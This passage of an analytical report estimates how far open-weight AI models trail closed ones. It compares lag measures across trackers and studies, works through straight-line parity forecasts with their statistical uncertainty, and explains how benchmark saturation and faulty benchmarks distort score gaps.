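| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | yaroslavvb: 2.2 months | CAISI: about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | yaroslavvb: 3.4 months | Cloutier and colleagues: 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index: 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01, ECI: 4.4–5.3 months |

The longer estimates fall from 16 months to about five. The shorter ones start at just over two months in July 2024 and have fluctuated since, with no clear decline.

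### Two lags for Llama 3.1 405B

The estimates for 405B differ by a factor of seven, although the models' release dates are undisputed. Most of the difference comes from which closed model each estimate compares it with.

Raschka's tracker covers 2024 to 2026 and measures how much earlier a closed model first scored at least as high as each record-setting open model. The scores come from the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison page for open-weight models, describes the index as an item response theory estimate. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, so models that took different tests can be put on one scale.

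Seventy-one days is exactly the time between the releases of GPT-4o and 405B. Epoch AI's 16 months is the time since GPT-4. Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond results show how much the lag depends on that choice:

| Closed model | Score | Released before 405B by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33% | 497 days |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 141 days |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 71 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 33 days |

405B scored 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first closed model to score at least that much, so by Raschka's rule this benchmark alone would give a lag of 33 days. But the standard errors are about three points, too large to distinguish 405B from GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. Measuring the lag from either of them, 71 or 141 days, would be just as defensible. 405B scored well above GPT-4 on this test.

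Both published figures are correct, but they measure different things. A company that needed a GPT-4-level model it could run itself waited about 16 months for one. In July 2024, closed developers had been at 405B's level for about ten weeks.

The two answers differ so much because the closed frontier hardly moved for a year. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly 12 months after its release, according to Epoch AI, and no model since has led for much more than three. An open model in early 2024 would therefore count as about a year behind if it scored slightly below GPT-4, but only weeks behind if it scored slightly above. Small scoring errors can still shift the measured lag today, but usually by a few months at most.

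Either rule gives a consistent series if the analyst keeps to it. Raschka's lags at release do not fall steadily: they are 71 days for 405B, 130 for R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The time open models take to equal a given closed model has fallen, from 16 months for GPT-4 to between five and six months for the models of late 2025. Raschka's count also implies that K3.1 Pro overtook Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, after about five months. Comparing GPT-4's 16 months with K3.1 Pro's 64 days mixes the two rules and gives an eightfold improvement that neither supports.

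### Why two studies find opposite trends

On yaroslavvb's tracker, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. But *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, finds that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 a month later, in January 2025, and has grown since.

The direction of the trend depends partly on the starting point. V3 answered without extended reasoning, and its lag is unusually long because the tracker pairs it with Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from the previous March. R1's lag is unusually short because it used the new reasoning method within months of the method's introduction. A trend line is therefore likely to slope down if it starts at V3 and up if it starts at R1, even if the endpoint is the same.

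They end in different places, however, partly because they test different things. Dborin calculated the lag separately for 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks. In coding, open models were 15 months behind at the start of the period and only one or two months behind at the end. On most of the other benchmarks the lag rose moderately, and the average across all 18 stayed almost flat. An index that gives coding and agentic work a lot of weight will therefore show open models catching up, while one with more reasoning tests and private questions may show them falling further behind. Dborin works for a company that sells AI services, but the flat average does little to promote them.

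The tracker's lags for 2023 are also unreliable, because it applies one recent version of the index to every model since 2023, including models far too weak for its questions. Their scores bunch together near the bottom, where the order is partly noise. yaroslavvb had to leave out Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, because the index ranked it above larger open models that were clearly stronger. This problem matters less for the fall after V3.

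The newsletter Interconnects also doubted the most recent part of the tracker's index. In a post soon after Alibaba released Qwen 3.5, it bet that the Artificial Analysis index had become somewhat unrepresentative of the frontier, rather than that open models were closer than ever. Among its reasons were complaints that Alibaba had trained the model towards benchmarks, and that an average can hide a single very different result. But when Kimi K3 came out in July, Interconnects accepted that the gap had narrowed, from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

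thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, was less impressed, with a median guess of six months and a minimum of four. He pointed out that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Epoch AI's series on those models, which runs from 2023 to the turn of 2026, puts them an average of seven months behind the American frontier, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. If K3 was on that line, it was roughly as good as earlier progress would have led people to expect.

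The Chinese series only roughly matches a series of open models, because it includes closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max and leaves out Meta's Llama models, which mattered most in 2023 and 2024. But since R1, most of the leading open models have been Chinese, so the two series now largely overlap.

The most recent narrowing also depends on one company. In November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The next-highest-scoring open models were Tencent's Hy4, at 35, and GLM-5.3, at 32. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the gap would have looked much wider.

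### SemiAnalysis's three eras

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles rather than following a single trend, with a closed lab jumping ahead using a new method and other developers then working out what it did and closing the gap. They divide the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, and use different benchmarks for each because the tests of one era are too easy for the models of the next. Within each era, they scale the scores on each test so that the best is 100, then average them. They ran most of the tests themselves.

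Their main finding is that open models take half as long in each era to match its first important closed model:

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

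The 17 months run from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023 to 405B's release. Starting from GPT-4's release instead would shorten this by only two weeks, provided that 405B matched GPT-4 too.

Three eras are very little evidence for a law of halving. Three numbers in random order will run from largest to smallest one time in six. The analysts also chose the eras, models and benchmarks after the events, partly by personal taste, as they acknowledge, which made it more likely that such a pattern would appear by chance.

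The middle figure is the weakest. Raschka's tracker has R1 matching o1-preview after 4.3 months. That would make the sequence 17, 4.3 and then 4.8 or 6 months, so the closing time would have fallen once and then stopped falling. WeirdML suggests a longer middle figure, since no open model had matched o1 on it after 11 months. The size of the last drop also depends on which closed model is the starting point. The closing time fell by almost half counting from Opus 4.5, but by less than a third counting from GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because experts found it reliable in use, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests.

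All the tests for the agentic era are recent, which limits memorisation. But Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that developers can still train models to do well on them, so the gap may be longer than 4.8 months. They prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their average.

Delays between training and release also shorten the measured closing times, but these delays appear to have been longer in the first era, based on SemiAnalysis's figures. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, while Fable 5 was released an estimated 114 days after Claude Mythos finished training. Counting from the end of training would lengthen every closing time, especially the early ones, so release delays are unlikely to explain the decline.

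The pace of closed releases makes a bigger difference. According to SemiAnalysis, a new frontier model came out every 213 days on average in the early scaling era, every 120 days in the reasoning era, and every 51 days in the agentic era. Dividing the closing times by these intervals puts open models a little over two releases behind in the first two eras and about three to four behind in the third. Each release still seems to be about as large a step as in 2023, since the frontier's average progress on the ECI works out at roughly 2 points per release in both the first era and the third. thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3, saying the lag is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

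The claim that the gap moves in cycles has better support than the claim that it halves. Closed models pulled further ahead on WeirdML with o1, on the ECI in late 2025, and in hacking in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The tests come from different organisations, and in each case open models had been closer shortly before. These results don't show that each cycle has to be shorter than the last.

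### What has narrowed since GPT-4

On every measure here, open models now take less time to match a new closed model than they took to match GPT-4. Even the highest current estimate, 8 to 10 months on private tests, is well below the 16 months for GPT-4. The closest to an exception is o1 on WeirdML, which no open model had matched when the data ended in mid-2025.

Sources disagree about the period since R1. SemiAnalysis, yaroslavvb's tracker and AISI's hacking tests all suggest that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. So does Mozilla's calculation, reported by Tom's Hardware, that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. But Dborin's average is flat, Raschka's lags rise and fall, and the 17-benchmark study finds that the gap has grown. The safest reading is that the lag fell substantially after the GPT-4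 period and has since fluctuated within a range of several months, with open models gaining most in coding.

The score gap does not show steady narrowing either. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the closed frontier rose by only about 4 points on Epoch AI's index, from 125.8 to 130.0. An open model that had just matched GPT-4 in July 2024 was therefore 16 months behind but only about 4 points below the frontier. In the first five months of 2026, the lag was four to six months, but the average gap was 8 points. The 2024 figure is rough, because the interval around GPT-4's score runs from 118.6 to 130.4 and the scale has changed between editions. Still, it is plausible that the score gap widened while the lag shortened, because closed models began improving faster, gaining about 20 points in the 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

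## How does a straight-line forecast of parity work, and how certain is its date?

The simplest way to forecast parity is to fit one straight line to the records set by closed models and another to those set by open models, then extend both until they cross. The resulting date is uncertain because a reasonable change of starting model can move the crossing by more than a year or eliminate it.

### The formulas

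Choose a date to count from and call it time zero. Let C₀ be the best closed score on that date and O₀ the best open score. Let b_closed be the number of points closed models gain per year and b_open the number open models gain. These rates are the slopes of the two lines. After t years the lines have reached:

C(t) = C₀ + b_closed × t

O(t) = O₀ + b_open × t

Subtracting the open line from the closed one gives the score gap, G(t). If G₀ = C₀ − O₀ is the gap at time zero, then:

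G(t) = G₀ + (b_closed − b_open) × t

Parity comes when the gap is zero, which happens at:

t = G₀ / (b_open − b_closed)

The time to parity is the current gap divided by the rate at which it is closing. Suppose closed models lead by 8 points and gain 10 a year, while open models gain 12. The gap closes by 2 points a year, so open models catch up in four years.

If open and closed models both gain 10 points a year, the gap stays at 8 points, so the formula's denominator is zero and there is no parity date. If open models gain only 9, the formula gives minus eight years. This means the two lines meet eight years in the past when extended backwards, and the forecast is a gap that keeps growing.

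The lines also continue past the crossing. In the example with rates of 12 and 10, open models lead by 8 points four years after parity and by 20 points after ten. Anyone who accepts the parity date from these lines should either accept that lead too or explain why the trends would change before then. One possible reason is that open developers learn a good deal from closed models and would have less to learn once they caught up.

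The same lines also give the lag. Closed models were at today's open score L years ago, and in those L years they gained exactly the present gap, so b_closed × L = G(t). Dividing by b_closed gives:

L = G(t) / b_closed

With a gap of 8 points and closed progress of 10 points a year, the backward-looking lag is 0.8 years, or nearly ten months. The forward-looking lag, G(t) / b_open, is the time open models need to reach today's best closed score at their own speed. In this example that takes eight months, but reaching parity takes four years.

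Some forecasters fit a line to the lag instead of the scores. If both groups progress in straight lines, this gives the same date, because the lag is the gap divided by a constant. In mid-2026, Dborin fitted a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since summer 2024. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026, a date Dborin offered partly as a joke. The average across 18 separate benchmarks was almost flat, so it gave no useful date.

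### A parity date from the ECI

All the scores below come from Epoch AI's May 2026 ECI table, which has enough history for a worked example. The index suits a straight-line forecast better than most single benchmarks because it has no maximum score.

| Model | Group | Released | ECI | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 14 March 2023 | 125.96 | 121.5–134.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Open | 18 July 2023 | 113.14 | 109.1–116.8 |
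| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Open | 25 July 2025 | 145.81 | 142.3–153.0 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 148.4–159.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 | 155.8–167.5 |

Kimi K2.6 is the highest-scoring open model in the table. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days later and might have scored higher, but the table lists it without an ECI score.

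From Llama 2 to Kimi K2.6, open models gained 38.5 points in 2.76 years, or about 14 points a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, closed models gained 33.4 points in 3.11 years, or about 10.7 a year. The gap in April 2026 was 7.75 points, and on these figures it was closing by 3.2 points a year. Dividing the gap by that rate gives 2.4 years, which puts parity in September 2028.

Starting the lines in summer 2025 reverses the result. Open models gained 5.8 points in about nine months from Qwen3 to Kimi K2.6, or 7.9 a year. Closed models gained 9.35 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, or 13.2 a year. The gap was widening by more than 5 points a year, so the lines never meet.

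Each of these slopes is calculated from two endpoints. A regression also uses all the records in between, so any single model affects the result less. Ordinary regression lines fitted to every record in the table from GPT-4 and Llama 2 onwards rise by about 14.1 points a year for open models and 12.7 for closed ones, and they cross around the middle of 2030. That is nearly two years later than the date from the endpoint calculation, although both methods use the same table and period.

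A straight line also fits the closed models badly. The regression line passes about 7 points below GPT-4's actual score, an error almost as large as the gap it is supposed to forecast. The endpoint line's slope of 10.7 implies that open models were nearly nine months behind in April 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to beat Kimi K2.6's score, came out only five months before Kimi K2.6.

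Closed models began improving faster partway through the period from 2023 to 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. A straight line fitted to that whole period averages the slow and fast phases, so it understates how quickly closed models have improved recently. If the closed trend uses Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since September 2024 instead of 10.7, closed models gain as fast as open models did over that whole period, and the forecast gives no parity date.

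The choice between 2023 and 2025 is one of many an analyst could make. The next table keeps the same final models, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but changes the first ones.

| First open model | First closed model | Open points per year | Closed points per year | Lines cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B, Feb 2023 | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 13.4 | 10.7 | February 2029 |
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 14.0 | 10.7 | September 2028 |
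| Stable Beluga 2, July 2023 | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 12.8 | 10.7 | December 2029 |
| Llama 3 70B, Apr 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Feb 2024 | 14.4 | 14.4 | Never |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 13.0 | 16.0 | Never |
| DeepSeek R1, Jan 2025 | o1, Dec 2024 | 9.4 | 12.3 | Never |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 7.9 | 13.2 | Never |

Only the rows that start in 2023 produce a parity date. They begin with open models far behind, and they include the year in which GPT-4 had hardly any competition and the closed frontier barely moved. The date is unstable even in those rows. Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2 two days after Llama 2, and using it as the first open model makes the forecast date 15 months later.

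Most of the later rows have the opposite bias. In July 2024 and again in summer 2025, open models had just come close to the frontier, so a line that starts at either point can show little further catching up. R1's release also explains some of the fall in the open rate. It raised the open record by 6.7 points, less than four weeks after DeepSeek V3, and a window that starts with R1 excludes that jump.

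### A parity date from task horizons

Mozilla's September 2026 estimate, which Tom's Hardware reported, makes parity look much closer. It uses task-horizon data from METR (2026), a research nonprofit. A model's task horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Mozilla calculates that this horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind.

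A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same distance. The formulas above therefore still work if the unit is one doubling instead of one point. Closed models gain 1/5.5 = 0.182 doublings a month and open models gain 1/3.9 = 0.256. A lag of 4.4 months at the closed rate is a gap of 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 doublings, which means the closed horizon is about 1.7 times as long as the open one. The gap shrinks by 0.075 doublings a month, so it would close in just under 11 months. Mozilla's data ran to 1 September 2026, which would put parity in July 2027.

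This calculation treats 4.4 months as a backward-looking lag, the time since closed models were at the level open models have now. Tom's Hardware describes it as the time open models take to reach the level closed models have now, which sounds more like a forward-looking lag. If so, open models cover the gap at their own faster rate, so the gap is 4.4/3.9 = 1.13 doublings and parity takes about 15 months, about four months longer than under the backward-looking reading.

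The open doubling time matters much more:

| Open doubling time | Months to parity |
|---|---|
| 3.9 months | 11 |
| 4.5 months | 20 |
| 5.0 months | 44 |
| 5.5 months | Never |

It is hard to measure a doubling time to within half a month with this data. The upper end of METR's interval for one closed model, Claude Opus 4.5, is 2.3 times its central estimate, even after METR added longer tasks to narrow the interval. That is larger than the whole gap between open and closed models in Mozilla's fit, which is a factor of 1.7. METR also used measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. It found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included.

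The forecast depends on the logarithmic scale too. Mozilla puts the closed models' horizon at 8 to 12 hours. At the 10-hour midpoint, its figures imply that the closed horizon rose from 4.7 hours to 10 over the previous six months, while the open horizon rose from 2.0 to 5.7. The gap shrank from 1.25 doublings to 0.8 but grew from 2.7 hours to 4.3, so straight lines through the horizons in hours would never cross.

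Both descriptions of the six months are accurate. The choice of scale affects the date at which a straight line reaches parity, but not whether parity has already arrived, because two models with equal horizons in hours also have equal horizons in doublings. The logarithmic scale is better here because horizons have grown by roughly steady multiples rather than by a steady number of hours. The ECI has no such obvious unit. Its points come from a statistical model of benchmark difficulty, and a different model could stretch parts of the scale and make a straight trend curve.

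Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described the report as partly advocacy. When Mozilla announced the first edition in July, it wrote that open models were "no longer playing catch-up" and were within 3% of the top closed systems. This advocacy is a reason to want someone else to reproduce the doubling times before relying on the parity date, though not a reason to reject them. A half-month change in a doubling time can double the forecast time to parity. Mozilla is more cautious in its chart caption than a straight-line forecast would be, writing that "the gap resets every release cycle."

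### Dividing by a small number

The uncertainty in all these dates comes mainly from the denominator, b_open − b_closed, which is a small difference between two larger estimates. On the ECI since 2023, the rates are 14 and 10.7 points a year, a difference of 3.3. An error of 1 point a year in either rate is less than 10% of that rate but almost a third of the difference.

A small change to a single score can therefore move the forecast parity date a long way. If Kimi K2.6's true score were one point higher, which is well inside its published interval, the gap would be smaller, the open line would be steeper, and the forecast date would be about six months earlier. Even GPT-4's score matters, although the model was more than three years old by then. If every other score stays fixed, the low end of GPT-4's interval gives parity in August 2030 and the high end gives August 2027.

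The usual plus-or-minus figure around the best estimate is a poor way to express uncertainty in a ratio whose denominator might be zero. Statisticians instead use Fieller's method, which tests each possible parity date to see whether the data rule it out.

Call the closing speed r, so that r = b_open − b_closed. If parity really comes after τ years, the gap at that time, G₀ − rτ, must be zero. The estimates of G₀ and r won't give exactly zero, so the method checks whether the result is close enough given the errors. For a 90% interval, and ignoring any link between the two errors, a date stays in if:

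|G₀ − rτ| ≤ 1.645 × √(s_G² + τ² × s_r²)

Here s_G is the standard error of the gap, s_r is the standard error of the closing speed, and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for a 90% interval. The τ² term is the important one, because an error in the closing speed has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes.

The ECI figures are a gap of 7.75 points and a closing speed of 3.2 points a year, which put parity 2.4 years after April 2026. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the average gap in early 2026 was 4 points wide, which suggests a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the standard error of the closing speed were 1 point a year, the method would give a range of 1.5 to 5.1 years after April 2026, or roughly late 2027 to mid-2031. This range extends much further after the central estimate than before it.

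Now suppose the standard error of the closing speed is 2 points per year. The earliest parity date that the data can't exclude is then about 1.1 years away, and there is no latest date. In fifty years, for example, the estimated gap is 7.75 − 3.2 × 50, or about −152 points, which looks like a very large open lead. But the standard error has by then grown to 100 points, so −152 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the data can't exclude parity in 2076. They also can't exclude any later date, or the possibility that the lines never cross. An ordinary plus-or-minus calculation would wrongly give a latest date about five years away.

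A 90% Fieller interval for the parity date has an upper bound only if the closing speed is clearly different from zero, meaning more than 1.645 times its standard error. For a speed of 3.2, the standard error must be below about 1.95. If the published intervals for the four scores are 90% intervals with independent errors, the standard error is about 2.2, so the parity date has no upper bound.

That 2.2 probably overstates the scoring error, because the models share benchmarks and some of their errors would cancel. But the simplified formula leaves out the link between errors in the gap and errors in the closing speed, which makes the interval wider. If Kimi K2.6's score is too high, the gap looks too small and the closing speed too fast, and both errors make the forecast date earlier. Neither calculation includes the effect of choosing one starting model over another.

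### Few records, shared errors and chosen windows

Fitting the line to more models would help little, because there are few independent ones. The ECI table has about twenty record-setting open models since Llama 2, and only four or five from July 2025 to April 2026. The rate measured over a short window has changed sharply with almost every release. Open models gained 4.7 points a year from Qwen3 to Kimi K2.5, which was released in January 2026. Kimi K2.6 raised that rate to 7.9 three months later. Adding Kimi K3, at the preliminary score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated in July, would raise it to about 10. The same company released all three Kimi models, so their scores may not be independent.

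Twenty records carry less information than twenty independent measurements would. Successive models from one developer share data and training methods, so if the index overrates one, it probably overrates the next. If open developers train harder for public tests, as some suspect, that would raise a whole run of recent open scores at once. Records also depend on one another because each has to beat the last. A standard regression treats the errors as independent, so it understates the uncertainty. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, twenty records carry roughly as much information as seven independent ones.

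The last difficulty is that analysts usually pick the starting date after seeing the chart. Llama 2 is a natural starting point because Cloutier and colleagues call it the first open model to approach the frontier, and GPT-5 is another because it was a famous release. But the gap was large at the first and small at the second, so anyone who had seen the chart would know which conclusion each would support. A confidence interval is calculated as if the analyst had fixed the window beforehand, so it doesn't cover this choice. An analyst can set a rule in advance, such as always using the last two years, or publish the result for every plausible start. On the ECI, the results for every start show that the forecast of parity depends on including 2023.

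### When a straight line is good enough

Straight lines forecast when open models will reach a fixed level much better than they forecast parity. In April 2026 the level to reach was GPT-5.5 Pro's score, 7.75 points above Kimi K2.6's. Open models would reach it in November 2026 at the long-window rate of 14 points a year, or in April 2027 at the short-window rate of 7.9. The two windows give completely different forecasts for parity, but these dates are only five months apart because the formula for a fixed level divides by the open rate alone, which is clearly well above zero.

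A straight-line forecast also becomes less reliable the further ahead it reaches. Almost any smooth trend looks straight over a short enough period, but the error from ignoring its curve grows with the square of the time. Suppose closed models now gain 14 points a year, and that rate rises by 2 points each year. A straight line would be off by a quarter of a point after six months. After 2.4 years, the time to parity in the long-window forecast, it would be off by nearly 6 points, which is most of the gap.

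A forecast can also cover too short a period for a straight line to be useful. Records improve in jumps, so whether open models reach a given level next month depends on whether a particular company releases a particular model. A straight line describes the average over several releases, which in practice takes at least a few months.

A straight line is therefore a fair approximation from a few months to about a year ahead, if the scale has no ceiling nearby and the rate of progress didn't visibly change during the period used to fit the line. On the ECI, the closed frontier meets the second condition in a window starting in September 2024, but not in one starting in 2023. A parity date also requires a closing speed that stays clearly above zero when the analyst changes the window. On the ECI the closing speed changes sign, so the data support at most a forecast of the gap some months ahead.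 Even that forecast has a wide margin. For October 2026, the long window gives a gap of 6 points and the short one gives a little over 10.

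## How does benchmark saturation distort the forecast?

The ECI has no maximum score, but most benchmarks run from 0 to 100%, so scores on them can't rise linearly for long. A score of 60% that rose by 20 percentage points a year would reach 100% in two years and could rise no further. Scores level off as they approach the maximum, even if the models keep improving at the same pace. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them.

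Benchmark saturation distorts forecasts of when open models will match closed ones because it affects closed models first. Their scores rise more slowly while open models are still gaining quickly, so the score gap shrinks whether or not open models are catching up in ability. Charts from 2024 comparing the two groups on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were vulnerable to this distortion because the leading models were already near the maximum score.

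### How ability turns into a score

Analysts usually link ability to score with the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and e is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Each extra unit of ability, or logit, multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7. Starting from 50%, the score rises to 73% after one extra unit, 88% after two, 95% after three and 98% after four. The first unit adds 23 points and the fourth adds only 3, because a model near the top has few questions left to get right.

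Now suppose that open models are always exactly one unit behind closed ones, and that both groups gain one unit every six months. Open models are then always six months behind. On a test with a difficulty of zero, the scores are:

| Month | Closed ability | Open ability | Closed score | Open score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
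| 18 | 3 | 2 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| 24 | 4 | 3 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

Between month 6 and month 18, the gap falls from 23 points to 7. At that rate it would close in just over five more months, so an analyst in month 18 would forecast parity in month 23. But in month 24 the gap is still 3 points, and open models are still one unit and six months behind. The two straight lines cross at a score of about 105%, which no model can achieve.

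Updating the forecast doesn't help, because each new line again puts parity a few months away. A line through months 18 and 24 reaches parity in month 28 or 29, but in month 30 the gap is still about 1 point.

Saturation distorts the time lag less than the score gap. Closed models reach 95% in month 18 and open models reach it in month 24, which gives the correct lag of six months. The lag depends only on when each group first reached a given score, so compressing the scale doesn't change it. Near the maximum, however, chance can determine which model reaches a score first. On a test of 100 questions, the 3-point difference between 98% and 95% is only slightly larger than its standard error of 2.6 points.

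An analyst can also undo the curve by converting each score back into ability with ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. The closed model's 98% becomes 3.9 and the open model's 95% becomes 2.9, which recovers the gap of one unit. But the conversion magnifies errors in scores near 100%. If the closed model gets one more question right out of 100, its score rises from 98% to 99% and its estimated ability rises by 0.7 units, which is more than half the size of the original gap.

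### Very hard tests hide the gap too

The curve is just as flat at the bottom. When a test's difficulty is four units above the closed models' ability and five above the open models', closed models score 1.8% and open models 0.7%. They look almost equal because both fail nearly everything. As both improve, the gap in scores grows to more than 20 points and then shrinks again, although open models are one unit behind throughout. A straight line fitted to the gap while it is growing would predict that open models will keep falling further behind.

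In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built a test of this kind from 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). A model that solved none would trail it by only 3 percentage points, whether it nearly solved several problems or made no progress on any.

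A new, harder benchmark can also reopen a gap that seemed to have closed. In month 24 of the example, the two models score 98% and 95% on the old test. If evaluators introduce a test that is four units harder, the same models score 50% and 27% on it the same day.

In CAISI's scores, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 1 point on GPQA-Diamond, which dates from 2023, and by 17 points on the newer ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

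Saturation probably explains only part of that difference. On the ability scale, the ARC-AGI-2 scores of 46% and 63% are about 0.7 units apart. If the same gap applied to GPQA-Diamond, Opus 4.6's 91% would correspond to about 84% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The flat top of the curve would shrink a 17-point gap to about 7 points, but CAISI measured a gap of only 1 point. The remaining difference could come from random error, the difference in subject, or training aimed at public tests.

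### When the maximum is below 100%

Some benchmarks saturate well before 100% because their questions or marking are faulty. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. With a ceiling of c, the formula becomes:

score = c / (1 + e^(D − C))

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The most common fault was a test that rejected working solutions because they didn't match particular details of the original code.

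About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. A model that had memorised the original fixes during training could score higher by passing some of the faulty tests.

The lower a benchmark's ceiling, the larger the ability gap implied by the same score gap. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on this benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. Those scores are 0.3 units apart if the ceiling is 100%, about 0.8 units apart if it is 84% (close to the gap on ARC-AGI-2), and almost 2 units apart if it is 80%. When the ceiling is uncertain and two models score near it, we can't tell from that benchmark alone whether they are close in ability or far apart.

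FrontierMath had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. An unchanged model could score higher on the revised edition, so a trend line should not join scores from before and after the revision.

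Audits of the same benchmark can also give different estimates of its ceiling. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. If no model can pass the tasks each audit flagged, the ceiling is about 70% by OpenAI's estimate and 76 to 85% by the independent audit's.

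### Why early scores can't locate the ceiling

An analyst can estimate the ceiling without an audit by fitting a logistic curve that leaves the ceiling unknown, but only after scores have begun to level off. The next table shows two curves with the same growth in ability, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with a ceiling of 60% and slightly easier questions.

| Month | Score with a 100% ceiling | Score with a 60% ceiling |
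|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| 18 | 26.9% | 22.8% |
| 24 | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 55.5% |
| 48 | 98.2% | 59.3% |

The curves are less than 1 point apart for the first year but 39 points apart after four years. On a 100-question test, a score of 11 or 12% has a standard error of about 3 points, so no fitting method could identify the models' curve from the first year's scores.

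The lower part of a logistic curve is almost exponential, so early scores grow by about the same percentage in each period. A benchmark with a low ceiling and easy questions can produce nearly the same early scores as one with a higher ceiling and harder questions, so early data can't separate the ceiling from the difficulty. The ceiling can be estimated only when growth slows, and by then much of the benchmark's useful life is over.

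Assuming the wrong ceiling can make open models appear to have caught up when they haven't. Suppose the ceiling is 60% and open models are again one unit behind. By month 48, closed models score 59% and open models 58%. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% would place both groups in the middle of the scale, where 1 point represents less than a twentieth of a unit. The groups would appear level, with no sign of saturation.

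### How long benchmarks last

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. In the long-window ECI forecast, parity is 2.4 years away, so a forecaster who used a single benchmark would often run out of useful scores before the predicted date.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026), the largest recent study of saturation, examines 60 text-only benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may restore the differences between models.

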